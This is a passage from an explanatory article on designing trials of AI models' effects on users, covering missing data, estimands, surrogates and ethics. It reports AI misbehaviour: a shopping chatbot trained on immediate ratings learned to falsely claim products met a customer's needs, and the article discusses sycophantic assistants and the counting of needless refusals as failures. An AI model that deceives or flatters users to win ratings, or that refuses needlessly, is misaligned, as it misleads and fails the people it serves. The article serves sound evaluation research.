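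The data alone can't rule out that the missing answers would have differed from those collected. Du and colleagues reviewed 13 randomized trials of chatbots, one of which had a 72% dropout rate. They judged the others, which were missing around 10% of their data, to be at low risk of bias because Little's test had indicated that answers were missing completely at random. The test checks whether people with different missing answers differ in the answers they did give. It can reveal that people who dropped out were more depressed at the start, but not that they became more depressed after leaving. In a small trial, it may miss even a difference at the start.

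*Cerina*, a pilot trial of an anxiety app for students, describes its missing data as missing completely at random. But it also suggests that people may have left because the app did not work or because they felt better, and in either case the data would not be missing completely at random. The results for participants who finished differed from the intention-to-treat results.

### Estimating the missing results

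Multiple imputation replaces each missing answer with plausible values based on the answers of similar people. In the table below, half the people in each arm of the invented trial start with milder stress and half with severe stress. The totals are the same as before.

| Arm and starting stress | Assigned | Finished | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid, milder | 100 | 80 | 56 (70%) |
| Candid, severe | 100 | 40 | 16 (40%) |
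| Flattering, milder | 100 | 90 | 54 (60%) |
| Flattering, severe | 100 | 90 | 36 (40%) |

Of the 80 people who left the candid assistant, 60 were severely stressed and 20 had milder stress. If they fared like the people with similar stress who stayed, 24 of the 60 and 14 of the 20 would have improved. Adding them to the finishers who improved gives 110 out of 200, or 55%. The same calculation gives 50% for the flattering assistant, so the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points among finishers to 5 among all participants.

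Filling each gap only once would make the result look too precise, because guesses would count as real answers. The computer therefore fills the gaps many times, perhaps 20, varying the guesses at random to make a separate copy of the data each time. The final estimate is the average of the copies' estimates. Its variance is W + (1 + 1/m) × B, where W is the average variance of the estimate within a copy, B is the variance between the copies' estimates and m is the number of copies.

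In this trial W is about 25 and B about 12, so the total variance is about 38 and the standard error rises from 5 to about 6 percentage points. The 95% interval around the 5-point difference runs from about −7 to 17 percentage points. Even if the assumption about the dropouts is right, the trial is too small to show which assistant is better.

Maximum likelihood gives a similar result without filling in the missing answers. It finds the averages and correlations that would make the observed answers most probable, including the starting scores of people who never answered again. Like multiple imputation, it normally assumes that answers are missing at random. *Differential attrition and engagement in randomized controlled trials*, a review of workplace programmes, warns that leaving out incomplete cases biases the results when the arms lose people unequally. If researchers have information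 on why people left, it recommends a method commonly used to calculate maximum likelihood estimates.

Because nobody can fully check that assumption, researchers should test how much the result depends on it. One form of sensitivity analysis assumes that dropouts did worse than similar people who stayed. If dropouts were half as likely to improve as similar finishers, the candid assistant's rate would fall to 45.5% and the flattering one's to 47.5%. The flattering assistant overtakes the candid one once dropouts' chances of improving are about 36% lower. Readers can then judge whether a gap that large is plausible.

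The penalty can differ between the two arms. People who leave a candid assistant because it irritated them may be doing well, while those who leave a flattering one may have realised that it wasn't helping. Researchers can vary the two penalties separately and publish the results for each combination, ideally choosing the range before they see the data.

### Deciding what quitting means

An estimand is an exact statement of the effect a trial is meant to estimate. It specifies the people, the treatments, the outcome, how the groups will be compared, and how to handle events such as participants quitting. If researchers leave out the last part, two correct analyses of their trial may disagree because they estimate different effects.

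| Question about an assistant | Treatment of a user who quits after a week |
|---|---|
| How do people fare if we offer it? | Count her result after a month, whatever she did in between |
| How many people stay and improve? | Count her as a failure |
| How would people fare if nobody quit? | Estimate how she would have done if she had continued |
| How do people fare while they use it? | Count her result on the day she quit |

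A health service usually wants the answer to the first question, but someone determined to finish the programme may care more about the third. The second counts popularity as part of the result, which makes sense if people can benefit only by staying, but not if they leave because the problem is solved. The fourth can mislead when an assistant flatters its users, because it measures their mood only while they are still enjoying the praise.

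How researchers should estimate missing results depends on which question they are asking. If they estimate a quitter's result from people who kept using the assistant, they come close to answering the third question, even if they call the analysis intention-to-treat. To answer the first question, they should base the estimate on people who stopped using the assistant but kept responding to the study, which is another reason to stay in touch with people who quit.

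Psychotherapy researchers often use an analysis that does not match the effect they are examining. *Moving Beyond Moderation to Identify Differential Treatment Effects of Cognitive Behavioural Therapy*, a review of 44 trials with anxious children, found this mismatch in 20 of them. A company can make the same mistake by promising that its assistant will help employees and then reporting results only for those who completed every session.

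### Comparing heavy and light users

Researchers who treat hours spent with an assistant as a dose, and check whether larger doses have larger effects, are comparing people who chose their own doses. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, assigned doses of warmth at random.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Everyone was supposed to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

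The analysis was far from intention-to-treat. The researchers excluded people who missed three daily tasks in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages per session, or did not complete certain surveys within 72 hours of being sent them. The results could easily have left out people who found their chatbot dull or were too busy with friends to talk to it.

Among those who remained, people who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier at the end, met other people less and were more dependent on the chatbot. The analysis adjusted for people's starting scores, though the starting scores for dependence came from the end of the first week, when the chatbot could already have affected them. The paper mostly describes the links as correlations, but its discussion says that extended use "can reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes".

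Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, object that the trial did not assign how long people spent with the chatbot, so lonely people may have talked to it more. People used it for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, which they think is too little to make many people lonelier.

To illustrate the problem, they invent a user whose loneliness score falls from 32, the worst possible, to 22. They argue that Fang and colleagues' model would still link his heavy use to his high final score, and recommend analysing changes in scores instead. But the model already adjusts for starting loneliness. Based on its published coefficient and the average starting score, it would predict a final score of about 30 for him. His actual score of 22 is lower, so it would count in the chatbot's favour.

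The objection to treating use as a dose still holds. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, and researchers couldn't tell from her starting score or the change in her score that the breakup came first. The starting questionnaire also measures loneliness imperfectly, so adjusting for it removes only part of the difference between lonely people and others.

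Adjusting for time spent can distort comparisons between randomly assigned groups too. The voice groups talked for 5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day and the text group for 4.4. When Fang and colleagues compared people with equal use, voice users were slightly less lonely. Suppose that lonely people talk for 5 minutes by text or 7 by voice, and others for 3 or 5. Among people who talk for 5 minutes, the text users are lonely and the voice users are not, even if voice has no effect on loneliness. This could explain at least part of the small advantage for voice.

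Ophir and colleagues would rather emphasise that participants became less lonely on average. That evidence is also weak, because the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the drop in loneliness. Ophir and colleagues add, more convincingly, that a lack of clear evidence for harm does not show that chatbots are safe. They recommend trials that randomly vary how long people use chatbots.

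An earlier trial found that heavier users did better than lighter users. Foran, Kubb and colleagues (2024), in *An Automated Conversational Agent Self-Help Program*, randomly assigned 1,345 American adults to Zenny, a scripted chatbot on WhatsApp, or to a choice of free self-help websites. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns WhatsApp. The participants were not paid, and only 42% answered the questionnaires a month later. The researchers used maximum likelihood estimation to include the rest in the analysis.

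Well-being rose by about the same amount in both arms (within-group d of 0.26 with Zenny and 0.24 with the websites), with no significant difference between them. Participants who answered and those who didn't had started with almost the same average well-being (43.3 and 43.1 out of 100). That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how the majority who didn't answer fared afterwards.

In the Zenny arm, people who used the chatbot on more days improved more in well-being. Foran and colleagues concluded that participation "played a crucial role in driving change". The randomized comparison does not support this, and, as with the chatbot Kai, people who were already improving or determined to improve may have used Zenny more. This was also the only significant result (p = 0.04) among 15 tests relating five measures of use to three outcomes, although the researchers had predicted a link with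 use.

Comparisons of this kind are common in research on apps. *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* notes that researchers often run them after the fact and publish them separately from the main trial. They help researchers choose what to test next, but a company can't conclude from them that getting people to use its assistant more will benefit those people more.

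### The effect on people who take up the offer

Researchers can still estimate how much an assistant helps its users without comparing heavy users with light ones. The complier average effect applies to people who use the assistant if the trial offers it and not otherwise. Its formula is

complier average effect = difference in average outcome between arms / difference in uptake between arms

In the invented example below, researchers offer an assistant to half of the participants, and 60% of those offered it use it. The figures are average stress after a month.

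| | Offered the assistant | Not offered it |
|---|---|---|
| People who would use it if offered (60%) | 14 | 17 |
| People who would not (40%) | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Everyone | 16.2 | 18 |

The researchers can't see the first two figures in the last column because they don't know which people in that arm would have accepted. They do know that the arms differ by 1.8 points and that uptake was 60% in one and zero in the other. Dividing 1.8 by 0.6 gives 3, the true benefit to users (17 − 14). Comparing users with non-users in the first arm would have given 5.5, and comparing users with everyone in the second arm would have given 4.

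The calculation relies on several assumptions besides random assignment. The offer must make no difference to people who ignore it, which is why 19.5 appears twice. This assumption would fail if people felt guilty about ignoring the assistant. There must be nobody who would use the assistant only if the trial did not provide it. The offer must also increase use substantially, because the calculation divides by that increase, and dividing by a small number turns a small error into a large one.

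The formula also works if some people in the second arm obtain the assistant themselves, because it divides by the difference in uptake between the arms. If uptake were 60% in the first arm and 10% in the second, and the outcomes still differed by 1.8 points, the estimate would be 1.8 / 0.5, or 3.6 points.

The result also depends on how the researchers define use. If they counted only the 30% who finished every session, the formula would give 1.8 / 0.3, or 6 points. This would be too high, because the 1.8 points include the benefit to people who used the assistant only a little. Any contact that could have helped should therefore count as use.

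In the Zenny trial, for example, well-being rose by 5.93 points among people assigned to Zenny and 5.58 among those assigned to the websites, a difference of 0.35. Of the 949 people assigned to Zenny, 375 (39.5%) used it in the first month, and it can be assumed that nobody in the website group did. The estimated effect on people who used Zenny is therefore 0.35 / 0.395, or about 0.9 points on a 100-point scale. A rough calculation from the published standard error gives a margin of error of about 8 points in either direction, so Zenny could have noticeably helped or harmed its users compared with the websites.

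The formula also assumes that being assigned to Zenny made no difference to people who ignored it, which is doubtful here. Some of them might have used the websites if the researchers had assigned them to those instead, so they could have missed some help. That would make Zenny look less useful to its users than it was. The formula works best when the comparison group receives nothing.

### What staying with an assistant means

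Companies track retention, the share of people still using a product after some time, partly because it is harder to fake than a rating. If someone sees that the letters an assistant helped her write worked, and she returns each time she has another difficult one to write, that is fairly good evidence that the assistant is useful to her, especially if she could easily switch to another.

Retention is much weaker evidence when people can't see the result, or when they return because of a notification, a routine or the pleasure of being agreed with. The project manager may not return for months if the assistant helps her settle her quarrel, but she may come back every evening to talk about it if the assistant keeps her angry. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they find out what happened to the quarrel as well as count her visits.

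Paying participants can also raise retention artificially, as it probably did in the long trials of flattery and warmth. Lopez-Alcalde and colleagues warn that incentives or reminders make the comparison unfair if only one arm receives them.

Satisfaction surveys are also prone to survivorship bias because they usually reach people who still use the product. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people, recruited mostly through online technology communities, about seven AI assistants. Daily ChatGPT users rated it 3.89 out of 5, while less frequent users rated it 3.28. People who had used it for longer were also slightly more satisfied. Awan and colleagues suggest that dissatisfied users had already left, though people may also come to like a tool more as they learn to use it.

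Survivorship bias may also have contributed to the survey's largest gap. People whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while those who started with another assistant rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues think a first experience sets people's expectations. But some people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using AI altogether, and a survey of active users would miss them.

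The bias can be large. Suppose 1,000 people try an assistant. 600 would rate it 8 out of 10 and the other 400 would rate it 4, for an average of 6.4. After a month, 60 of the first group and 300 of the second have left. The 640 who remain give it an average of 7.4, although no one's rating has changed. An assistant whose dissatisfied users leave quickly can therefore score higher than one whose dissatisfied users stay.

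A company can avoid this by surveying a random sample of everyone who started in a given month, including those who left, and by reporting how many replied. The project manager gave the questioning assistant a six and might well have stopped using it once she and her colleague were working together again. If she had, a survey of current users would have missed both her irritation and her benefit.

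## Running a trial on a general assistant

A therapist usually knows what a patient wants treated, but people who start using a general assistant want help with quarrels, spreadsheets, essays and much else, and most of them are not ill. They can also use a rival assistant at any time, and the company may replace the model being tested before the trial ends.

### Many aims and few symptoms

Someone who isn't depressed has little room to improve on a depression questionnaire, however much an assistant helps her. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a trial that gave some students a well-being app. Their positive feelings changed more favourably than those of the other students, but their negative feelings, such as anxiety and anger, did not, so a trial that measured only symptoms would have missed the benefit.

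Researchers can limit a trial to one use, such as personal advice, and score each person against a goal set before random assignment. A trial of everything people do with an assistant would reveal little about its personal advice, which is a small part of most people's use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 625 regular ChatGPT users. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

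### People who already use an assistant

If a company can't withhold an assistant, researchers can randomly choose who gets encouragement to use it, such as a free subscription or a reminder. Suppose 50% of the encouraged group use the assistant for advice, compared with 20% of the others. Dividing the difference in the groups' average outcomes by 0.3, the difference in usage, gives the complier average effect, which is the average effect on people who use the assistant for advice only if encouraged. This works only if the encouragement affects outcomes solely by increasing that use. An invitation that included tips on handling conflict would not qualify, because the tips themselves could help.

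Zhao and colleagues did the reverse and paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT's record of recent conversations for use on other devices. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and people in that group reported more in-person contact. The researchers found no significant difference in mood or general well-being.

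An assistant used mainly for work may therefore displace some human contact, perhaps because people ask it things they would otherwise ask a colleague. But participants knew which group they were in. The 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for complying and the one-day group only $5.71, which may be why 26% of the one-day group missed the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. All participants had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who rely on it most probably didn't take part.

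When a trial gives an assistant to only one arm, people in the other arm may use a rival assistant. Researchers call this contamination. If an assistant improves outcomes by 0.2 standard deviations compared with no AI, and 40% of the comparison arm use an equally good rival, the difference between the arms shrinks to 0.12. That is a fair estimate of what the assistant adds to the help people already have, but it underestimates the benefit of AI compared with no AI.

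Researchers need to ask participants in both arms every week which assistants they used and what for. Software can check some of the answers, but not all. The extension in Zhao and colleagues' study worked only in Chrome, so they would not have known about another assistant on a participant's phone unless the participant mentioned it.

A company can run a trial without withholding the assistant from anyone by randomly assigning users to different versions of it. This shows which version to release, but not whether any version is better than having no assistant. Colleagues who compare their assistants may notice differences, so it can be better to give everyone on a team the same version.

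### A model that changes during the trial

Researchers can freeze the model by using a dated version that the developer no longer alters, so that everyone in an arm gets the same treatment. Ibrahim and colleagues did this in their trial of flattery, as did Luettgau and colleagues in the UK trial of personal advice, but both teams used versions of GPT-4o that were already more than a year old.

A frozen model may also differ from the product people use, because a consumer chatbot adds its own instructions, memory and safety filters. Anthropic's guide for researchers, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, advises against testing a model through the API, the connection programmers use, to answer questions about a consumer chatbot.

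Researchers who test the live product can record the model version and instructions behind every reply. They should also keep assigning people to all arms throughout the trial. If an update changes the model mid-trial, they can then compare people who joined at the same time and used the same version. Comparing users before and after the update would mix its effect with the effects of the season, the news and a different set of users.

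If the model starts giving dangerous advice, the developer should correct it in every arm immediately, without waiting for the trial to end, and the researchers should record the date.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial needs about 16 / d² people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of d. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, where 1.96 corresponds to a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. An effect of 0.2 therefore requires 400 people per arm, and an effect of 0.1 requires 1,600. If 15% drop out, the researchers need to recruit about 471 and 1,882 per arm, respectively.

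Contamination and weak encouragement greatly increase the number of participants a trial needs. The table is based on an assumed true effect of 0.2 from using the assistant and does not account for attrition.

| Design | Difference between arms | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in one arm uses an assistant and nobody in the other does | 0.20 | 400 |
| 40% of the comparison arm use an equally good rival | 0.12 | 1,111 |
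| Encouragement raises use by 30 percentage points | 0.06 | 4,444 |

Assigning whole teams also increases the number of people the trial needs. If teams have five members whose outcomes correlate at 0.05, it needs 1 + 4 × 0.05, or 1.2, times as many people. Adjusting for a good baseline measure reduces the number needed. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.7, the adjustment reduces the unexplained variance to 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of its original value, so about 204 people per arm are enough to detect an effect of 0.2.

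Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the difference in loneliness they found. Surveying each participant more than once made smaller effects detectable, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.03) and needs repeating in a larger trial.

### A protocol for a personal-advice assistant

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new advice assistant, which asks questions like those that annoyed the project manager, improves people's lives. An independent team could register every rule and threshold, then run the following trial.

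The participants are 1,413 adults who each have a conflict or decision that could change within two months. The researchers exclude people at risk of self-harm or in abusive relationships and direct them to help. They also check identities, because someone who signed up twice could be assigned to two arms. In a survey by Lopez-Alcalde and colleagues, 28 of 68 researchers said that checking identities was harder in trials of mobile health tools than in other trials.

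A computer assigns 471 people to each of three arms. The first arm uses the advice assistant for four weeks. The second uses a sham assistant built on the same frozen model. The sham is equally warm and asks as many questions, but it asks only about neutral details and gives no advice. People in the third arm get no assistant from the trial but can use whatever they normally would, including other AI. The researchers pay everyone the same amount for answering questionnaires and nothing for using an assistant.

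| Time | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Before assignment | Personal goal and its five possible results; depression (PHQ-9); well-being (WHO-5); usual use of AI |
| Day 1 | Expected benefit from 0 to 10, after a five-minute tryout; guess at which version it is, after the first full conversation |
| Week 2 | Alliance, with separate scores for goals, tasks and bond |
| Every two weeks | PHQ-9; adverse events; use of other assistants |
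| Week 4 | Satisfaction from 0 to 10, including people who have quit; WHO-5 |
| Week 8 | Goal score (the primary outcome); WHO-5 |
| Month 6 | Goal score; whether the person would make the same decision again |

The main test compares goal scores in the first and third arms at week eight, when people have had time to act on the advice and some of the novelty has worn off. Kirk and colleagues found that their warmer versions improved people's mood at first, but that this effect shrank over repeated sessions. An interviewer who doesn't know which arm each person is in scores the goals.

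The harm rules are the same in every arm. If someone reports thoughts of self-harm, a clinician contacts them the same day. A clinician also calls anyone whose PHQ-9 score has risen by 6 points or more. Halfway through the trial, an independent board compares how many people in each arm have reliably deteriorated. It pauses an assistant if the rate in that assistant's arm is at least 7 percentage points higher than in the third arm. With 200 people per arm and a usual rate of 6%, a 7-point difference is about three standard errors, so chance alone would rarely trigger a pause.

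The researchers use an intention-to-treat analysis and keep sending questionnaires to people who quit. They fill in missing goal scores by multiple imputation, basing the estimates for quitters on other quitters who kept answering. They then repeat the analysis with a range of penalties for missing answers in each arm.

Before the trial, the company says it would count an average satisfaction of 7 as a success, and the researchers set 0.2 as the smallest worthwhile effect on goals. The assistant pleases its users without benefiting them if average satisfaction is at least 7 and the whole 95% interval for the effect on goals is below 0.2. The table shows four possible results.

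| Satisfaction | Effect on goals (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 | 0.25 (0.11 to 0.39) | Benefit |
| 8.2 | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) | Pleasing without benefit |
| 8.2 | 0.10 (−0.04 to 0.24) | Pleasing, with the benefit uncertain |
| 5.9 | 0.25 (0.11 to 0.39) | Benefit despite modest ratings |

A nonsignificant result isn't enough for the second verdict, because the trial might have missed a worthwhile benefit. With 400 people per arm at the end, the interval extends about 0.14 in each direction. If the assistant has no effect, the trial has about an 80% chance of ruling out a benefit of 0.2.

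The researchers compare the assistant with the sham only if the main test shows a benefit, which limits the risk of false positives. If the two do about equally well, people may have benefited mainly from having something sympathetic to talk to. The trial could easily miss an advantage of 0.1 for the advice, since detecting that would take about 1,882 people per arm.

### Calibrating cheaper signals

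A company can't run this trial for every update, but it can use one trial to find out which easier-to-collect signals predict people's goal scores and could serve as surrogates, or stand-ins, for them. Candidates include immediate ratings, ratings given later, scores for transcripts and conversations with simulated patients.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) sets out the conditions a surrogate must meet when AI-generated responses replace people's. The same conditions apply to ratings. The first, the Prentice criterion, is that among people with the same surrogate score and starting characteristics, the distribution of outcomes must be the same in every arm. Suppose that, among similar people who rate their assistant 8, the average goal score is 53 with a questioning version and 49 with a flattering one. Ratings then fail the criterion,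 even if they predict goal scores well within each arm.

The second condition is that the surrogate has the same relationship to the outcome wherever the company uses it. If a rating of 8 went with a goal score of 53 in the trial, it must also go with a score of 53 for the next version of the assistant.

Persson and colleagues tested AI predictions against 417 real experiments on news headlines. Phrasing a headline as a question lowered the share of readers who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. A language model that estimated the clicks for each headline predicted only 39% of that effect. The best method of calibrating its estimates against real clicks recovered 68%, and chance could explain the remaining gap. The researchers warn that checks on past treatments can't prove that a surrogate measure, such as predicted clicks, will work for a new treatment.

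A company can, however, keep checking its predictions. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) calibrated cheap scores from an AI judge against a small sample of more expensive scores. With expensive scores for 5% of the sample, the method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost. It also detected that the calibration did not hold for one system designed to defeat it. The test measured response quality, so it doesn't show that any score predicts what happens to users. To check that, a company would have to follow a sample of each new version's users for eight weeks and compare their goal scores with the predictions.

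### Why training can ruin a surrogate

A surrogate can work well until a developer trains a model to raise it. Suppose a rating is the sum of benefit and flattery, which are uncorrelated across existing versions of an assistant and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Ratings and benefit then correlate at 1 / √1.25, or 0.89. But if flattery is easier to increase than benefit, training on ratings may produce a version that is rated 2 points higher because of added flattery alone and helps users no more than before.

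Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, showed something similar with shopping chatbots. They trained one on ratings from simulated customers, collected straight after the conversation. As training went on, satisfaction rose but the true value of the customers' choices fell. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed, although neither did. They trained a second chatbot on ratings collected after the simulated customers had learned more about how their purchase had turned out.

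They then had 200 people each shop with one of the two chatbots, and asked for a rating before and after revealing whether the product met the buyer's needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the reveal (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the reveal (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Ratings given before the reveal did not differ clearly between the two chatbots. They were significantly related to the true value of people's choices with the second chatbot but not with the first, so training seems to have made the first chatbot's ratings uninformative about that value.

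Later ratings are less reliable for personal advice, because a user rarely finds out so clearly whether the advice was right. An assistant that keeps talking to her in the meantime might also persuade her that a bad decision turned out well.

### Transcript graders and simulated patients

A transcript grader is usually an AI model that scores conversations. Luettgau and colleagues trained one on advice that clinicians, careers coaches and relationship counsellors had rated for harm. It distinguished safe advice from harmful advice with 96% accuracy, up from 77% before this training. When rating how harmful the advice was on a five-level scale, it chose the correct level 70% of the time.

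Even 96% accuracy may not be enough when harm is rare. The researchers estimated that about 9 in every 10,000 of the model's messages potentially contained harmful advice. In those 10,000 messages, a grader that wrongly flagged 4% of the safe ones would raise about 400 false alarms, so people still have to review what it flags.

A transcript also doesn't show how the user is doing. Morrin points out that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and proposes asking them directly. After a conversation, users could report how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers could also ask how users slept that night. A trial could test whether these answers predict users' goal scores better than the transcript does.

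Simulated patients let developers test a model before any real person is at risk. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) ran 369 therapy sessions between six AI agents and 15 simulated patients with alcohol problems. Each patient was a language model with a record of feelings, such as hopelessness, that changed in response to what the agent wrote. Some agents validated delusions or failed to respond well to suicide risk.

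These are serious faults, and finding them does not require a trial. But a simulated patient has no life that could improve, so a simulation can at most predict whether real patients would benefit. Steenstra and colleagues note that no study has shown that tests with people acting as patients predict whether real patients get worse, and there is even less reason to assume that tests with simulated patients do.

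A company could test this by running simulated patients on every version it has put through a trial and checking whether the results rank the versions in the same order as the goal scores. With three versions, a random ranking would match one time in six, so the company would need results from many versions. It should also keep writing new scenarios because, as Morrin notes, a fixed set of test prompts loses its value once developers train on it.

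### What developers now measure

OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) a few months after withdrawing a sycophantic update to ChatGPT. The post says the company cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about clicks or time spent. OpenAI also counts how often people return, although they may return to an assistant that does not help them. OpenAI promises better measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment", but the post does not explain how the company would tell whether people had done what they came to do.

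After adding training data based on its research into personal guidance, Anthropic measured sycophancy directly and found half as much in relationship guidance from Claude Opus 4.7 as from Opus 4.6. Less sycophancy could plausibly benefit users, but Anthropic says it is still unclear what good guidance means or how to measure it.

Another Anthropic study looks for signs that talking to Claude disempowers people, meaning that it makes their beliefs less accurate, shifts their value judgements away from those they really hold, or leads them to act against their values. The study found that potentially disempowering conversations were becoming more common. Disempowerment is an effect on people, so conversations alone can show a risk of it but can't establish that it happened.

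Both companies also test how models handle long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Morrin describes a 40-turn OpenAI test in which an August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as conversations grew longer, while an October version remained more stable.

Outside researchers are becoming more involved. Anthropic is offering $5 million in grants for independent evaluations of users' well-being, and has run a pilot in which METR and others studied how people use Claude. In its guide, Anthropic asks applicants to check AI graders against human experts and to count needless refusals as failures, along with harmful replies. If needless refusals weren't counted, a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing to help anyone.

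A company can learn much more from these measures than from thumbs-up ratings, but none of them compares users with similar people who don't have the assistant. The four-week trial that OpenAI ran with MIT didn't make that comparison either.

### The ethics of sham and flattering arms

Participants in a sham arm go without something that might help them. This is easier to justify if nobody yet knows whether the real assistant works, and if participants can still seek other help and will get the real assistant afterwards. Researchers can tell participants beforehand that the versions differ and that one may lack some features. At the end, researchers should explain who had which version and why.

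Giving some participants a deliberately flattering assistant is harder to defend because the researchers suspect that it does harm. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants consented but did not know which assistant they had, and a university ethics board approved the research. Such trials can be valuable because many people already use flattering assistants and nobody is checking the effects. But they can still harm participants, for example if someone ends a good friendship because the assistant encouraged it.

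The safer trial compares an assistant's ordinary behaviour with a less flattering version, so nobody gets more flattery than usual. If the research question requires extra flattery, researchers can limit how long it lasts, exclude people in crisis, and switch it off when someone mentions medication, violence or another matter where a mistake would be hard to undo. Afterwards, they should tell participants that the assistant had instructions to agree with them, and offer a candid second opinion on anything participants discussed with it. Morrin suggests testing different levels of sycophancy in supervised experiments with people who have agreed to share their transcripts and health records.

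Safeguards can also change what a trial measures. Luettgau and colleagues told participants to treat the assistant's advice with caution, which was responsible but may have made them less likely to follow it. Researchers have to accept some loss of realism and should report the warnings they gave.

### Are trials too slow?

A company may replace a model within months, so the results of a trial can arrive after people have stopped using the model. Lopez-Alcalde and colleagues cite a review that describes the same problem in trials of smartphone treatments in psychiatry.

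The trial need not take long. Zhao and colleagues ran theirs between early May and early July 2026, including a follow-up two weeks after it ended. A company with millions of users could recruit 1,413 people in a day or two and have the main result of the advice trial about two months later. It could also keep the old model running for the participants.

Some findings may also remain relevant after the tested model is retired. Developers have to decide how readily each new model should agree with its users, and a trial that varies agreement can inform that decision. The effect may differ in a more capable model, so the company would need to repeat the trial from time to time.

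A company could also run a platform trial, in which new versions enter as old ones leave. It would randomly assign a small share of new users to the current version, the next version or an unchanging reference version, and follow them for eight weeks. To keep the test fair, researchers would compare each version's users only with people who started on the reference version during the same period.

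None of this shortens the wait for outcomes that take years to appear, such as whether users keep their friends or can still write well without help. To study those outcomes, researchers have to stay in touch with participants from earlier trials, and by the time they have results, few people will still use the models they tested.
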